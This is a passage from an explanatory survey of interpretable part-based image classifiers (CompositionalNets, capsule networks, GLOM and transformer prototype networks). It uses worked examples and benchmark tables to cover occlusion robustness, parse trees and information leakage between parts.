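A car's wheels appear in different places from the side and from the front, so CompositionalNets use four layouts for each class. Before training, the procedure sorts the images of a class into four groups by how their parts are arranged, without viewpoint labels, and computes one layout from each group.

### Treating a position as occluded

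The model multiplies the likelihoods of all positions, so a bush in front of the rear wheel could ruin the score of a car that is otherwise in plain view. CompositionalNets therefore allow a second explanation for each position. An occluder model has its own part probabilities $\beta_k$, which are the same everywhere in the image and come from photographs without any of the target objects. (There are actually five occluder models, some better suited to plain surfaces and others to textured ones, and the best-fitting one counts.) If $\pi$ is the assumed probability that a position is occluded, the class score is

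$$\text{score}_y=\max_m\sum_i\max\Big\{\log\big[(1-\pi)\,p(f_i\mid y,m)\big],\ \log\big[\pi\textstyle\sum_k\beta_k\,p(f_i\mid k)\big]\Big\}.$$

This example calculation uses a row of three positions, invented numbers and one viewpoint per class. The photograph shows a car from the side, with a bush hiding the right-hand wheel. The last three columns give the probability of the part that the photograph shows.

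| Position | Part in the photograph | Car layout | Bicycle layout | Occluder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Wheel | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Middle | Door | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Right | Foliage | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose that $p(f_i\mid k)$ is 10 for the part shown and 0 for all others, and that $\pi$ is 0.3. At the left position, the car layout gives 0.7 × 10 × 0.8 = 5.6 and the occluder model gives 0.3 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the car layout explains that position better. The same is true at the middle position. At the right position, the car layout gives 0.007 and the occluder model gives 2.4, so the model marks that position as occluded. The car's score is the sum of the logs of the larger values, log 5.6 + log 5.6 + log 2.4, or about 4.3. For the bicycle, the larger values are 4.2, 0.35 and 2.4, so its score is about 1.3.

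Without the occluder model, the bicycle would score log(6 × 0.5 × 3) = 2.2 and the car log(8 × 8 × 0.01) = −0.4, so the network would choose the bicycle. The bicycle's layout allows for foliage because it often shows through the wheels. With the occluder model, the right-hand position adds the same amount to both classes' scores, so only the two visible positions affect the decision.

The car's score also depends on where the parts are. If the wheel and the door swap positions, and the car layout gives each a probability of 0.1 in its new position, the score drops from 4.3 to 0.2. A rule that only added up parts would score both arrangements equally.

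After the clustering, gradient descent adjusts the dictionary and the layouts. The loss penalizes wrong answers, and two further terms keep the parts close to real patch features and the layouts close to what the training images show. When Kortylewski and colleagues left out both terms, average accuracy on their occlusion tests fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, barely above an ordinary network's 83.4%, but accuracy on fully visible objects stayed at 99.5%. The formula was the same, but its parameters presumably no longer described where parts are. A formula that looks readable and high accuracy on normal photographs are therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a layout.

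### Accuracy on hidden objects

The main tests use vehicles from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs annotated with the pose of each object. The researchers pasted white boxes, noise, textures or cut-out objects over the vehicles and trained the networks only on vehicles in full view. With cut-out objects, the hardest kind of occluder for the ordinary networks at moderate occlusion, the results were:

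| Network | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an older CNN | 99.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 62.2% |
| CompositionalNet on VGG-16 (fourth block) | 97.4% | 95.5% | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| ResNeXt, a newer CNN | 99.7% | 94.5% | 76.7% | 55.9% |
| CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | 99.7% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 83.3% |

In the 2019 study, five people got 98.3% right at the heaviest level of occlusion, so the model still had room to improve. The study also found that adding an occluder model to four layouts per class raised average accuracy from 76.6% to 87.1%. With the occluder model, using four layouts instead of one added only about three percentage points.

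Real occlusion gives a similar but weaker result. On vehicles from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt classified 87.7% correctly at 60–80% occlusion, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary ResNeXt. That is a difference of nine photographs, since only 73 have this level of occlusion. Training both networks on MS-COCO images with artificial occluders pasted in reduced the difference to two photographs (91.8% against 89.0%).

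The advantage also shrinks with more classes. On 100 ImageNet classes with 60–80% of the object covered, the better of two CompositionalNets reached 16.0% accuracy, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary ResNeXt trained on images with random squares cut out. On fully visible objects, the CompositionalNet was about three points worse.

An independent benchmark found no advantage at all. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, cropped 88,000 images of 23 classes from videos in which objects naturally hide one another. The CompositionalNet was the least accurate model on the full test set. Kassaw and colleagues also showed 20 people a subset of 552 images:

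| Model | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| Swin, a vision transformer (with blended training images) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

The CompositionalNet started lower and lost more as occlusion increased. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that their scenes and classes are more varied than the vehicle datasets. The classes include tigers, parrots and fish, whose parts move much more than those of a bus. Kortylewski and colleagues had themselves named animals as a case that needed a better model. The crops may also have hurt performance. If a box encloses only the visible part of an animal, the animal is off-centre and every part is in the wrong place for the layout.

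### What a reader learns from the layouts

The dictionary, the layouts and the occluder models are the same for every photograph, so they belong to the global explanation. They show which parts the network uses to recognize a bus, where those parts should appear and which views of a bus it distinguishes. The winning viewpoint and the map of occluded positions are local because they depend on the photograph. The map is still a better local explanation than most heat maps, since it records which positions the network treated as occluded when computing the score.

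Kortylewski and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence, most of it qualitative, that these pieces represent what they appear to. For the dictionary, they show example patches and use network dissection, which compares the areas where a unit is most active with labelled objects and parts. After clustering, more units matched vehicle parts, such as doors, and units no longer matched irrelevant labels, such as pots and caps. But the method only counts units whose overlap with some label passes a threshold, which doesn't establish that a part keeps its meaning across all the images in which it contributes to a score.

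Each class has four layouts. Comparing them with the recorded camera angles shows that each layout for cars, buses and bicycles covers a narrow range of angles, but the aeroplane layouts don't. Aeroplanes also pitch and bank, and four layouts are too few to cover the combinations.

The occlusion maps have the best quantitative support, because the researchers know where they pasted the occluders. The maps separate hidden from visible positions well, although the test only includes photographs that the network classified correctly. VGG-16 versions locate occluders better than ResNeXt versions, and earlier layers locate them better than later ones. However, the ResNeXt version with the weaker maps is the most accurate classifier. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that ResNeXt's features change little when something covers the object.

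If a feature in the most accurate CompositionalNet still resembles a wheel when the wheel is hidden, information must be leaking into it from elsewhere in the image. The sizes of the receptive fields are consistent with this. In VGG-16, they are 100 pixels wide after the fourth block and 212 after the fifth, by the standard formula, and in the last layers of ResNeXt they cover the whole photograph. The layout can therefore place a wheel at the lower left when much of the evidence for it comes from the door.

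A proper test would measure how consistent each dictionary entry is across images, classes and viewpoints. To measure leakage, researchers could alter the pixels outside a part and record how much the part's likelihood changes. They could also show people the layouts and ask them to predict the network's answers on new photographs, preferably including some it gets wrong.

### The price of a layout

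Keeping positions makes the rule much longer. With 12 classes, four viewpoints, 600 parts and a grid of at least 14 × 14 positions, the 2019 model has about 5.6 million layout probabilities, whereas QPM describes 200 bird species with 1,000 links. Most of the probabilities are probably close to zero, because parts such as wheels appear in only some positions. A developer could draw the layouts as 48 pictures, one per class and viewpoint, with the most likely part written at each position. A person could read these in an afternoon, but they would simplify the network, so someone would have to measure how often they lead to the same decision.

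Under this rule, once the class and viewpoint are fixed, every position contributes independently, with no terms for pairs of parts, so a reader can study the positions one at a time.

The other drawback is that the layout is rigid. A deformable part model can shift a part and incur a penalty, but a CompositionalNet can only spread a part's probability over neighbouring positions in advance. The object also has to be centred. When Kortylewski and colleagues used boxes proposed by a standard object detector, average precision (a measure of detection quality) on fully visible MS-COCO vehicles was 60.0%. It rose to 89.4% when the model searched for the object's centre and corners itself.

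### Filters that each stand for one part

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, use "compositional" differently. They train the filters in one late layer of an ordinary CNN so that each responds to a single part, such as a bird's head, or a single region, such as the sky. Unlike CompositionalNets, their network has no dictionary or stored layout.

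The method sorts the filters into groups $A_1,\dots,A_K$ and rewards filters in the same group for being active in the same places. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two filters is the correlation between their activation maps over the training images, plus 1, so it runs from 0 to 2. The added loss is

$$L=-\Big(\frac{W_1}{T_1}+\dots+\frac{W_K}{T_K}\Big).$$

Here $W_k$ adds up the similarity of each filter in group $A_k$ to every filter in the same group, itself included, and $T_k$ adds up the similarity of each filter in $A_k$ to every filter in the layer. With four filters in two groups of two, each fraction is 8/12 if filters in the same group are perfectly correlated and filters in different groups are uncorrelated. If filters in different groups are instead active in exactly opposite places, each fraction rises to 1, the best possible value. Training requires no part labels and alternates between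 regrouping the filters and adjusting the network's weights.

Shen and colleagues tested the filters by measuring how each one's active area is divided among labelled parts. If a share $P_j$ falls on part $j$, the filter's inconsistency is $-\sum_j P_j\log P_j$, which is zero for a filter that always stays on one part. A filter could also score low by covering very little of the image, so they compared networks whose filters explained equal shares of the pixels. Their filters were more consistent than those of ordinary CNNs, which were barely more consistent than randomly shuffled activation maps. Their filters were also more consistent than those of an earlier method that could only learn parts in ball-shaped areas.

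Accuracy fell slightly in most cases, for example from 98.7% to 97.1% for VGG-16 on single animal categories. But these are mostly yes-or-no tasks; on CUB, the network only had to tell birds from other things, not name the species. Shen and colleagues expected too few filters per category if there were many categories, so their multi-class test used just six kinds of animal. The consistency measure in that test only distinguished each animal from its background, so it did not assess parts. The layers after the trained one are ordinary, so the method gives a reader clearer components but no readable rule for combining them.

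### From flat layouts to 3D objects

Four flat layouts only crudely approximate the shape of a solid object, and later work in this line replaced them with 3D models. *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025) reports that neural mesh models, which attach features to the surface of a simple 3D shape, began as a way to estimate an object's rotation. Later versions could also classify objects robustly, but they couldn't handle several objects in one image.

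*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) turns one of these classifiers into an interpretable model called CAVE. Each class is modelled as a box with feature vectors spread over its surface. Training uses recorded poses to rotate the box so that its features line up with those of the photograph. The original classifier has tens of thousands of surface features, too many for a person to inspect, so CAVE clusters those of each class into a short list of concepts.

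Pham and colleagues also ran some of the quantitative tests that CompositionalNets lacked. They measured how much a concept's area overlaps a marked part, how far it spreads across parts, and how much its location on a 3D model of the object varies between photographs. The accuracies are for PASCAL3D+ photographs, with and without added occluders.

| Network | Accuracy, 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Overlap with a part (higher is better) | Spread over parts (lower is better) | Change of 3D location (lower is better) |
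|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.3% | 80.7% | 55.5% | 27.2% | 0.108 | 0.680 | 1.490 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet-50) | 96.1% | 88.3% | 73.9% | 50.1% | 0.062 | 0.330 | 1.332 |
| CAVE | 99.4% | 96.9% | 86.6% | 54.7% | 0.152 | 0.636 | 1.053 |

CAVE's concepts stay in place best as the object turns, as one would hope from a 3D model, but an overlap of 0.152 is still low. PIP-Net's prototypes are much better confined to single parts, though Pham and colleagues point out that the measure of confinement penalises a sensible "wheel" concept if the labels separate rims from tyres.

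CAVE is much easier to interpret than a CompositionalNet, mainly because it ignores the spatial layout when it classifies. It assigns each patch feature to the most similar concept across all classes, and a class's score is the sum of the similarities assigned to its concepts. Geometry shapes the concepts during training, but the final rule again adds up parts regardless of their position, so a car with its wheels on the roof would still be classified as a car.

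CAVE also needs a recorded pose for every training image. This requirement may not last, because *DINeMo* (2025) trains neural mesh models without any 3D annotations and estimates the poses of partly hidden cars nearly as well as a fully supervised mesh model. *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) represents objects as explicit graphs of parts and tests this approach on new benchmarks with occlusion, but it mainly aims to discover the objects in a scene rather than explain a classifier's decisions.

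## How capsule networks and GLOM build a part-whole tree for each image

A CompositionalNet stores where each part should appear and needs a separate layout for every viewpoint. Capsule networks instead store how a part's pose (its position, size and orientation) relates to the pose of the whole object. That relation stays the same when the camera moves, so in principle it covers every viewpoint. For each photograph, the network should then build a tree in which, say, a person contains a face, the face contains an eye and the eye contains a pupil. Researchers call this a parse tree, after the diagrams of how words in a sentence group into phrases.

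*How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) cites psychological evidence that people see objects this way. When people imagine a cube standing on one corner and try to point out the corners between the top and the bottom, they typically point to four, arranged in a square, but there are six. People apparently describe a shape relative to its own familiar axes and lose track of it when they have to use different axes.

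Neural networks have fixed wiring, so they can't easily represent part-whole trees, which differ from image to image. Capsule networks and GLOM, Hinton's later proposal, handle this problem differently.

### Routing by agreement

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced CapsNet, the first full implementation of the idea. Its neurons are arranged in small groups called capsules, each of which outputs a vector. The vector's direction encodes the properties of a part or object, such as its pose. The vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that the part or object is present.

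Each part capsule $i$ predicts the vector of every object capsule $j$ by multiplying its own output $u_i$ by a learned matrix:

$$\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}\,u_i.$$

If a wheel is tilted by ten degrees, for example, the matrix from "wheel" to "car" can predict a car that has the same tilt and extends up and to the right of the wheel.

The network then works out which object each part belongs to. It keeps a running score $b_{ij}$ for every pair, starting at 0, and repeats four steps:

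$$c_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}},\qquad s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i},$$

$$v_j=\frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert},\qquad b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+v_j\cdot\hat u_{j|i}.$$

The first step divides each part among the objects using coupling coefficients $c_{ij}$, which sum to 1 for each part. The second step adds the parts' predictions for each object, weighted by these coefficients. The third, called squashing, shrinks the total to a length below 1 without changing its direction. The last step raises the score of a part-object pair when the part's prediction points the same way as the object's vector.

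Here is one iteration with two part capsules and two object capsules (car and bus), using invented predictions. All four prediction vectors have the same length, but the two for the car point in more similar directions than the two for the bus.

| Part capsule | Prediction for car | Prediction for bus | Agreement with car | Agreement with bus | New coupling to car | New coupling to bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
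| Wheel | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Window | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All couplings start at 0.5. The total for the car is 0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.8, 0). The total for the bus is (1, 0), which becomes (0.5, 0). The wheel's agreement with the car is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 1.6, and its agreement with the bus is 0.5. With these scores, the first formula gives new couplings of 0.75 to the car and 0.25 to the bus. On the next pass, the car's vector grows to a length of 0.9 and the bus's shrinks to 0.2. Both parts are now assigned mainly to the car, and because a vector's length is also its class score, the network classifies the image as a car.

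Sabour and colleagues used three routing iterations. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, CapsNet had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for an ordinary CNN with over four times as many parameters. It was also more accurate on slightly rotated, stretched or skewed digits (79% against 66%), although it had never trained on such changes.

Routing contributed little to the MNIST result. With a single iteration, all the couplings are still equal when the network produces its output, so there is effectively no tree. The error rate was then 0.29%, or four more errors per 10,000 images than with further iterations. Routing mattered more when two digits overlapped and the network had to divide the strokes between them. It reduced the error rate on that task from 7.5% to 5.2%.

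### What stays fixed after training

The matrices $W_{ij}$ and the routing procedure are the same for every image, but the network computes new couplings each time. In the MNIST version, 1,152 part capsules feed ten digit capsules, so there are 11,520 matrices, with about 1.5 million weights in total, and 11,520 couplings for each image.

A readable tree for one image is therefore a local explanation, like CHiQPM's hierarchy. It shows that the network assigned the wheel in this photograph to the car, but not where it will assign a wheel in the next one, just as one parsed sentence doesn't give the grammar of a language. A global explanation would have to state what each capsule detects, what the numbers in its vector encode, and what spatial relation each important matrix represents, such as "the wheel is at the lower corner of the car and tilts with it". It would also have to state which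 trees the routing can produce, which is hard to work out from the matrices because each coupling depends on the predictions from all the other parts in the image.

Sabour and colleagues tested what the numbers in a digit capsule's vector represent. They trained a second network to redraw each digit from its capsule's vector, then changed one of the 16 numbers at a time and observed how the drawing changed. One number almost always controlled the digit's width, and others controlled stroke thickness or the size of the loop in a 6, though some mixed several properties. They ran no comparable test on the 1,152 part capsules, which, unlike the digit capsules, are not tied to a digit by the class labels.

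*Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) comes closest to a grammar. It rounds the couplings to a few values, collects the resulting trees in a dictionary, and tries to train networks that need fewer trees. A short dictionary would be a step towards a global explanation, but a reader would still need to know what the capsules in the trees represent.

### The search for a parse tree

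All of this assumes that trained capsule networks contain parse trees. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on 121 CapsNet architectures. Most had more capsule layers than the original CapsNet, to allow a deeper tree.

Their first test was whether routing depends on the image. For a capsule with $n$ possible parents, they recorded its couplings over many images and measured how much each coupling varied. They compared this with a perfect router, which always picks exactly one parent and picks each of them equally often:

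$$\text{targets}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{std}(c_i)}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\big(1-\tfrac1n\big)}}.$$

With four possible parents, a perfect router scores 4 and a capsule whose couplings never change scores 0. A capsule that switches between two parents, choosing each equally often, scores 2.3. The table shows the averages over ten networks trained on digits.

| Capsule layer | Capsules in the layer | Capsules still in use after training | Capsules active in an average image | Routing targets |
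|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 (digits) | 10 | 10.0 | 3.1 | – |

Capsules in the middle layers route their output almost the same way in every image. Only the last step of routing varies much, probably because the class labels affect it directly. A reader could learn fixed routes once, but they would help explain the network globally only if the capsules along them represented parts, and the other tests suggest that they don't.

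If a capsule detects a part, it should be active in some images and inactive in others, but all 16 capsules in the lowest layer were active in every image. Rotating or shifting a digit should change the direction of a capsule's vector but not its length, because the part is still there. In the experiments, the length also changed, and it changed more as the distortion increased.

Many capsules also became "dead", with outputs near zero for every image. This happened to about ten of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer, and to 29 of 32 in one layer of a deeper network. Mitterreiter and colleagues trace this to the training signal, because the update to a capsule's matrices is proportional to the capsule's output, and the update to the output is proportional to the matrices. Once both are close to zero, neither can recover. This also limits how many layers a network can use effectively. On CIFAR10,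 a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best accuracy fell from 79% with two routing layers to 43% with six.

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that no parse tree emerges, and for CapsNet the evidence is strong. Digits may have too few parts to fill five layers, but routing varied even less on CIFAR10. A more serious reservation is that their networks use different early layers from the original CapsNet. In the original, each part capsule receives input from a window 17 pixels wide in a 28-pixel image. In their networks, every capsule draws on practically the whole image, so it is less surprising that the capsules didn't specialise in parts. They repeated only the viewpoint test with the original early layers, and it failed there as well.

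The paper's results only partly support its claim that networks classify better with all couplings fixed at the same value than with routing. Fixed couplings did better in all 21 digit networks it lists, but on CIFAR10, routing did better in 19 of the 21 listed networks and tied in the other two. Routing can evidently help accuracy without producing a tree.

### A capsule network with named concepts

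Some later capsule models still aim for a readable tree, including *ParseCaps* (Geng, Wang and Xu, 2024), which was designed for medical images. Its higher layers have fewer capsules with longer vectors, as one would expect if they represent wholes made from parts, and its routing sets weak couplings to exactly zero. On CE-MRI, a set of medical scans, it classified 99.4% of images correctly, compared with 92.2% for CapsNet.

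Geng and colleagues call the structure "parse-tree-like" because a capsule can still have several parents. They considered allowing only one parent but expected this to lose features and cause overfitting. The readable part is a single capsule at the top, in which each number represents a medical concept. If a dataset has labels for the concepts, training ties each number to its label. This gives doctors a list of named findings, which may well be more useful than a tree. But separate class capsules make the diagnosis, so a correct list of findings doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on them.

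### GLOM and its islands of agreement

By 2021, Hinton saw a basic weakness in capsules. Each capsule is permanently assigned to one type of part, so a headlight and an eye must either share a capsule or have separate ones. A shared capsule can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face, while separate capsules prevent the network from reusing what headlights and eyes have in common.

GLOM, which Hinton describes as an imaginary system, has no capsules for particular parts. It divides the image into a grid of locations and gives each location a column of about five vectors, one for each level of the tree. At the tip of a nose, the column might hold vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. At every step, the network replaces each vector with a weighted average of four things: a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, the vector's previous value, and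 an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns. In that last average, the weight that location $x$ gives to location $y$ depends on how similar their vectors $h_x$ and $h_y$ are:

$$\text{weight}(x,y)\ \propto\ e^{\beta\,(h_x\cdot h_y)}.$$

The network scales the weights so that each location's weights add up to 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much more weight similar vectors get.

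Suppose location $x$ has the vector (1, 0) and two neighbours have (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). With $\beta$ = 5, the weights in the average for $x$ are 73% for itself, 27% for the similar neighbour and 0.5% for the other. The average is about (0.94, 0.17), so $x$ moves towards the similar neighbour and the other has almost no effect. If this continues, groups of locations settle on nearly identical vectors, which Hinton calls islands. All locations on the nose should share one vector at the nose level, and all locations on the face should share one at the face level, so that the nested islands form the parse tree.

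Islands would make the tree for a single image easy to see, even if nobody could say what the individual neurons do. But they would make a global explanation harder than with capsules, because GLOM has no fixed list of parts. A part is a point in a continuous vector space. Only the networks that predict one level from another stay fixed, and these are ordinary multi-layer networks, which a person can't read. Hinton says GLOM's main disadvantage is that its knowledge of a particular type of object is no longer confined to a small group of neurons.

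GLOM lets information leak between parts by design. Every location on a face receives the same face vector, which influences the level that represents the nose. The eyes can therefore help the network interpret an ambiguous blob as a nose. This is sensible for recognition, but it means that some of the evidence for the nose comes from other parts of the face.

### Agglomerator and natural images

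Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, turned the GLOM proposal into a working classifier called Agglomerator. In their illustration, a single column represents a patch as part of an ear, then a head, then a dog at successive levels, and neighbouring columns agree over larger areas at higher levels.

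Radwan and Shehata (2024), in *FEDPARTWHOLE*, write that Agglomerator had promising results on toy datasets but cite later work in which it failed on more complex natural images. Their own tests on two datasets, PACS and VLCS, support this. PACS shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The network trains on three of these styles and then classifies images in the fourth. VLCS has five kinds of object from four photograph collections, and the network trains on three collections and classifies images from the fourth.

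| Network | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomerator | 34.8% | 52.2% |
| MobileNet, a small CNN | 55.0% | 67.7% |
| CCNet, Radwan and Shehata's network | 75.7% | 71.7% |

The comparison puts Agglomerator at a disadvantage, because the other two networks benefit from pre-training on large image collections. CCNet is also based on GLOM, but it uses Segment Anything, a widely used model for outlining objects, to help find its islands. For every patch, Segment Anything supplies three masks, typically of the whole object, a part and a smaller part. A pre-trained encoder turns these masks into the column's starting vectors, which CCNet updates only once. Radwan and Shehata present pictures of islands as evidence that their network has learned meaningful hierarchies, but the pictures show the starting vectors, so they are mainly evidence about Segment Anything.

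### Modern GLOM's five-level faces

*Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (Modi and Rawat, 2026) addresses a common failure of networks like these, in which the vectors at different levels become identical. If a nose and a face have the same vector, the vectors no longer encode the part-whole tree. The paper's remedy is the canonical lock, an angle between a part's vector and its whole's vector that stays constant even if the vectors rotate.

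Training has two loops. In the inner loop, which needs no labels, a bottom-up network turns each part vector into a vote for the whole, and the votes update the whole's vector. A top-down network then learns to recover the part from the whole. The outer loop uses labels to train the encoder that produces the vectors.

The main demonstration uses CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs. Modi and Rawat labelled 11 regions at the finest level, such as the left eyebrow and the upper lip, and merged them step by step into seven, five, three and two. Five classifiers, one per level, then label every pixel. For a pixel on the left eyebrow, the five labels are "left eyebrow", "eyebrows", "upper face", "face" and "face".

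This tree is easy to read, but Modi and Rawat wrote it in advance and trained the classifiers to reproduce it. It is the same for every face, and only the outlines of the regions change. Five ordinary segmentation networks, each trained on one level of labels, could produce the same kind of output.

The accuracies also suggest that the levels don't always fit together. For one sample face, Modi and Rawat report accuracies of 91.9%, 90.0%, 91.6%, 96.9% and 98.2% from the finest level to the coarsest. The classes at the second level are merged from those at the first, so a pixel with the right label at the first level should also have the right label at the second. If the figures are shares of pixels, the drop from 91.9% to 90.0% means that at least 1.9% of the pixels are right at the first level but wrong at the second, which contradicts the tree.

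Modi and Rawat found that the inner loop converges even when the part and whole vectors are random, so a low training loss is not evidence that the islands are meaningful. They leave broader measurements to a later paper.

### Trees made of slots

Much recent work on dividing images into objects without labels uses slots, which are vectors that compete for patches of the image. Most models have a single flat set of slots. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues tested two simple ways of adding a second level of slots in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (November 2026). One model finds seven object slots and then finds part slots within each object's region. The other starts with 32 part slots and groups them into seven objects. Both models take DINOv2's patch features as input and learn by reconstructing them.

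They compared the results with PACO, a collection of photographs with annotated object parts. A part counted as found if the overlap between the slot and the annotation was at least half of their combined area. The first model found 2.2% of the parts and the second 1.7%. When a part was found and its slot's parent matched an annotated object, the parent was correct in 96% of cases for the first model and 98% for the second, but these cases made up less than 1% of all annotated parts.

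The extra level helped slightly when a language model used the slots to answer questions about images. The first model scored 48.4%, compared with 47.5% for seven flat slots. Much of that gain came from having more slots, since 35 flat ones scored 48.1%. DINOv2's patch features, used without slots, scored highest at 49.3%.

Even an accurate tree of slots would be a local explanation. A given slot can hold a chair leg in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so a reader has no fixed components to learn. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues see a different problem, in the training objective. A chair can be treated as one object, as a back, a seat and four legs, or as dozens of surfaces and edges, and reconstructing features doesn't favour the division a person would choose. They suggest adding signals from language and video, since motion helps reveal which surfaces belong together.

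## How IsoPartFormer tests whether a part's evidence comes from that part

In GLOM, information passes between parts by design. It also does so in most other part-based networks, but as a side effect that the explanation doesn't show. A network can attribute evidence from a bird's wings to its head, so someone who studies the head won't find the reason for the decision. IsoPartFormer prevents this leakage by processing each part without access to the others. The IsoPartFormer paper also introduces a test of how much other networks depend on leakage, and most of the networks tested did badly.

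### How the wings get into the head's vector

Self-attention adds a weighted mix of all the patch vectors in an image to each patch's vector. Suppose an image has two patches, a head and a wing, and each vector has two numbers, one for a red crown and one for a white wing bar. The head's vector starts as (1, 0) and the wing's as (0, 1), and each mix is 70% the patch's own vector and 30% the other patch's. After one round, the head's vector is (1, 0) + (0.7, 0.3) = (1.7, 0.3). After two rounds it is about (3, 1), so a quarter of it describes the wing.

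The class token is another route, because it gathers information from the whole image and patches can attend to it. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced this route in DINOv2. By the 15th layer, some background patches gave about 40% of their attention to the class token, and a few layers later they carried an unusual amount of information about the whole image. Blocking the route improved the features for tasks such as finding objects, but it doesn't isolate the parts, because patches can still attend to each other directly.

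A CNN feature can carry evidence from anywhere in its receptive field, which may extend beyond the part it is meant to represent. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) found that in most of the CNNs used by earlier prototype networks, every patch feature's receptive field covered the whole image, although the explanations outlined only a small part of it. Their network, PixPNet, takes its features from layers with smaller receptive fields. On uncropped CUB photographs, it reached 75.3% accuracy with a CNN whose receptive fields covered 10% of the image on average, 79.8% with one at 53%, and 81.8% with one at 100%.

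In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether prototype networks use pixels outside the area where a prototype is most active. They outlined that area and searched for changes to the pixels outside it that would weaken the match. In one example, the prototype's activation fell by 75% although nothing inside the outline had changed. Because the search was adversarial, these are worst cases. They show that outside pixels can matter, but not how much they matter in ordinary photographs.

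### Three part-based classifiers built on transformers

ProtoPNet's method works poorly on a vision transformer. *ProtoPFormer* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the prototypes often matched the background, and attributes this to self-attention, which spreads whole-image information to every patch. The network compares some prototypes with the class token and others with single patches. Before the last layer, it discards the patches that contribute least to the class token, keeping 81 of 196 on CUB. A penalty also pushes the patch prototypes towards compact, separate regions. These steps control where the matches lie, but the remaining patches have already absorbed information from the discarded ones in earlier layers.

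ProtoViT, which Baniecki and Biecek trained to recognise birds from car parts, has more flexible prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly et al., 2024) describes each prototype as a set of smaller vectors. The network matches these one at a time with neighbouring patches, so the matched region can follow the outline of a wing. Before matching, ProtoViT subtracts the class token from every patch feature to emphasise what is distinctive about that patch. Because the class token carries information from the whole image, every comparison depends on the whole image too. Accuracy drops substantially without the subtraction.

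PDiscoFormer, which Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, introduced, has no separate prototypes for each class. It discovers a small number of parts that all classes share, using only class labels. Each part $k$ has a learned vector $p_k$, and so does the background. Every patch feature $z_i$ is divided among them according to distance:

$$a_{ik}=\frac{e^{-\lVert z_i-p_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\lVert z_i-p_l\rVert^2}}.$$

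Squared distances of 0, 1 and 2 to three such vectors give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, the network adds random noise to the distances. It averages the patch features, weighted by these shares, to get one vector per part. A single linear layer turns each part's vector into class scores, and the network averages these over the parts to get the final scores.

Class labels alone don't determine what a part is, so training adds several other losses. They require every part to appear somewhere in each batch of images, to move with the object when the image is rotated or shifted, and to differ from the other parts. Each patch should also belong clearly to one part, usually the same part as its neighbours. Earlier methods instead required parts to be small and compact, which suits a beak but not a snake or a spray of flowers. On a set of flower photographs, two parts found by PDiscoFormer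 overlapped with the flowers by 74%, compared with 5% for an earlier method on a similar transformer.

PDiscoFormer classifies 88.8% of CUB photographs correctly with eight parts. A reader could learn the eight parts in minutes, but the linear layer applies 768 weights per class to each part's vector, so the reader still can't tell which features of a bird's head count towards a species.

### Can a wing predict the shape of the bill?

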